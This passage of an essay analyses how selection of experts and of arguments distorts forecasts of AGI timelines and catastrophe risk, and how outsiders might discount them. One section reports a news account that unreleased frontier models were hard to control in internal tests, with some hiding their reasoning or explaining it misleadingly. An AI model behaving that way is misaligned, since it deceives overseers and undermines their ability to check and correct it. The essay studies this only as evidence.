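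The date changes most in the first few steps away from pure noise. Raising the share from 0% to 25% brings the date about seven years closer, while raising it from 75% to 100% brings the date only one year closer. An outsider who thinks the AI Futures Project has even a little real foresight should therefore expect AI much sooner than the panel does.

### Why timelines and risks need separate discounts

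The scored forecasts, including those Todd compared, are about the pace of AI, so they are a reason to move down the timeline column but provide little evidence about the risk column.

Timeline and risk estimates were also only weakly correlated (−0.25) among the specialists at the summit. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The real relation could be stronger. If either an early date or a high risk estimate helps a person get invited, this selection will weaken the link between them among the guests (Berkson's paradox).

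Different groups of experts are also selected for different beliefs. Expecting AI to be powerful soon may draw people to companies that build it, while expecting it to be dangerous draws others to safety research. Each group's answers are probably most distorted on the belief that drew its members in.

An outsider who now expects AI sooner should still raise their risk estimate, but only once. The panel's experts thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. The summit's guests mostly expected AGI in the early 2030s, so their 25% estimate already reflects fast progress. An outsider who raises the pool's risk estimate to account for faster progress, and then moves towards the guests by the full gap of 3.8, counts faster progress twice.

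### When arguments are selected too

These calculations correct for missing people. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, argues that selection also affects arguments. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that advanced AI will be dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into the case against. People who initially put the danger at one in a million usually work on something else, so their objections may be weak. But a member of Sempere's forecasting group suggested that these objections might be much stronger if somebody forced these people to spend years developing them.

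Suppose there are ten good arguments for danger and ten against, and each one multiplies or divides the odds of danger by 1.2. All twenty together leave the odds unchanged. If the specialists have found eight of the arguments for danger but only three of those against, they will multiply their odds by 1.2^5, or about 2.5, even if they weigh each argument correctly. A survey of people outside the field can't correct this, because they haven't thought of the seven missing objections either. The assumed factor of 1.5 for the guests' learning could come entirely from such a one-sided search.

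A commenter who worked on research communications at MIRI replied that this matters less in an old field. When people have argued about a question for decades, the thousandth argument will rarely change the answer as much as the tenth did, and readers can judge the existing arguments for themselves. The commenter is right if the search for arguments is nearly complete. In the example, specialists who had found all ten arguments for danger and nine against would be wrong by a factor of only 1.2. But Sempere doubts that people looked hard enough to find the objections. The commenter partly agreed that critics' efforts had been shallower, more like trying to win a casual argument than working on the problem full time.

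MIRI's history is a better answer to the charge of selection. According to the same commenter, its founders wanted to build AGI as quickly as possible and only later concluded that it was dangerous. Peter Thiel, their first big donor, stopped supporting them within a few years because he found them too pessimistic. Neither their initial beliefs nor their funding explains that change of mind. However, this is evidence only about the founders, since people who joined MIRI later already knew its views.

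Sempere also distrusts how people's estimates often rise after they move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live. He thinks that isolating people from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to accept unusual beliefs, whether true or false. The commenter from MIRI replied that social pressure elsewhere is stronger in the other direction, since the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction and most people need time and company to take it seriously.

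Selection also affects sceptical groups. Another commenter argued that Google's engineers probably understand AI software better than most safety researchers do, and that many of these engineers are not worried. But someone who was very worried might have refused to build AI for Google. The commenter from MIRI added that machine learning researchers have financial and social reasons to call their work safe, and that they greatly outnumber the people who study AI's dangers.

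Listeners can also create the filter themselves. In another online discussion, one person said they paid attention only to people who had shown they could reason seriously about strange futures, and knew of none who put the risk below about 10%. Someone replied that a very good thinker who considered such futures unlikely, or impossible to influence, would have no reason to spend time demonstrating this skill.

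### What happens when people announce a discount

A commenter on Sempere's essay who works at 80,000 Hours described "deferring at a discount" as a common way of using specialists' estimates. The commenter finds the arguments of highly worried researchers fairly persuasive, arrives at a lower but still substantial probability, and then reduces it to close to 5% because of the problems Sempere describes.

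The commenter pointed out that this habit could reward specialists for stating more extreme numbers. Suppose outsiders divide specialists' odds by 3. A specialist who believes the risk is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, would have to say 50%, or 1 to 1, for outsiders to arrive at 25%. If outsiders notice and start dividing by 9, the specialist would have to say 75%. Outsiders would then adjust an honest specialist's 25% to less than 4%.

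Another commenter accepted that this incentive could exist but didn't see people acting on it. They suspected that many people say 5% to mean "I can't rule it out", and asked why the number should be 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000. Some forecasters do give much lower numbers, such as the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

Specialists have no incentive to state a higher number if the discount depends on something that number can't change, such as scored forecasts or a belief recorded at entry. Outsiders should also check whether an estimate already includes a discount. For example, Sempere's figure of about 10% already allows for selection, so reducing it again for selection would be a mistake.

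### Worried staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

Sometimes the people with the best evidence are also heavily selected for their prior beliefs. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen unnamed sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it.

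These employees have seen tests that outsiders can't see, which is a strong reason to listen to them. But prior beliefs about AI probably influenced who took these jobs. Anthropic in particular attracts people who already take the dangers of AI seriously, though those who think the danger is extreme may refuse to work there or may have left. A worried employee also has more reason to talk to a reporter than a colleague who thinks the tests went well.

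The number of sources is therefore weak evidence of how common the worry is. If the companies have 10,000 employees between them and only 1% are this worried (both figures are assumed), there are still 100 potential sources, about four times as many as the reporter needed.

Selection explains other parts of the report less well. The sources disagreed about what to do: some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Their agreement that the models are hard to control is more convincing because they drew different conclusions from it. The words "no longer believe" also describe employees changing their minds after joining, which the beliefs they joined with can't explain, although employees who became less worried were unlikely to have made the news.

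The companies' spokespeople had different incentives from the employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. Companies may benefit from making their models sound powerful, but delays are costly, so these statements give some support to the employees' account.

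An outsider can treat the whole report as one observation. Suppose such a report would appear 80% of the time if the strongest models can't be controlled, and 40% of the time if they can. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and an outsider who began at even odds should move to 67% that they can't be controlled. If a large company always has two dozen worried employees, such a report would appear almost regardless, and the ratio is close to 1. In either case, the outsider's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 should change less, since companies may hold the models back or find a way to control them.

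Letting outsiders examine the evidence would be more useful than having more anonymous sources. METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic is an example, though it covers only one question. METR's staff may also be selected on belief, but they don't depend on employees choosing to speak.

### What surveys could ask

Most of the numbers in these examples are assumed because nobody has collected the survey answers that would replace them. The most useful data to collect would be applicants' beliefs at entry, as in Shulman's test. A later survey of the same people could also ask what changed their minds. If many of them named the same report or colleague, an analyst would know to count that source only once.

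Panels that survey the same people repeatedly already offer a way to measure change. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel will run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The same 264 people have rated twice how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose by 0.20 levels among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters. New recruits can't have caused these changes, because the comparison excludes anyone who didn't answer both times. That also excludes everyone who stopped answering.

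Surveys should also ask people why they joined the field, and whether they would have joined if they had thought the risk was 1% or that AGI was 50 years away. If most say yes, the field's estimates need only a small correction for entry. People may not know what they would have done, so it would help to compare their answers with those of applicants who turned down a place. Applicants who declined because of salary or location are especially useful, since they know many of the arguments and their beliefs had little to do with their decision.

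People who left the field may matter most. In the risk example, the guests' odds rose by a factor of 1.5 after they joined. Suppose another 30 people had joined with them and left after their odds fell by half. The geometric average of the change in odds for all 89 people would be only 1.04, so the pure noise estimate would fall from 7% to 5%, the AI authors' existing estimate.
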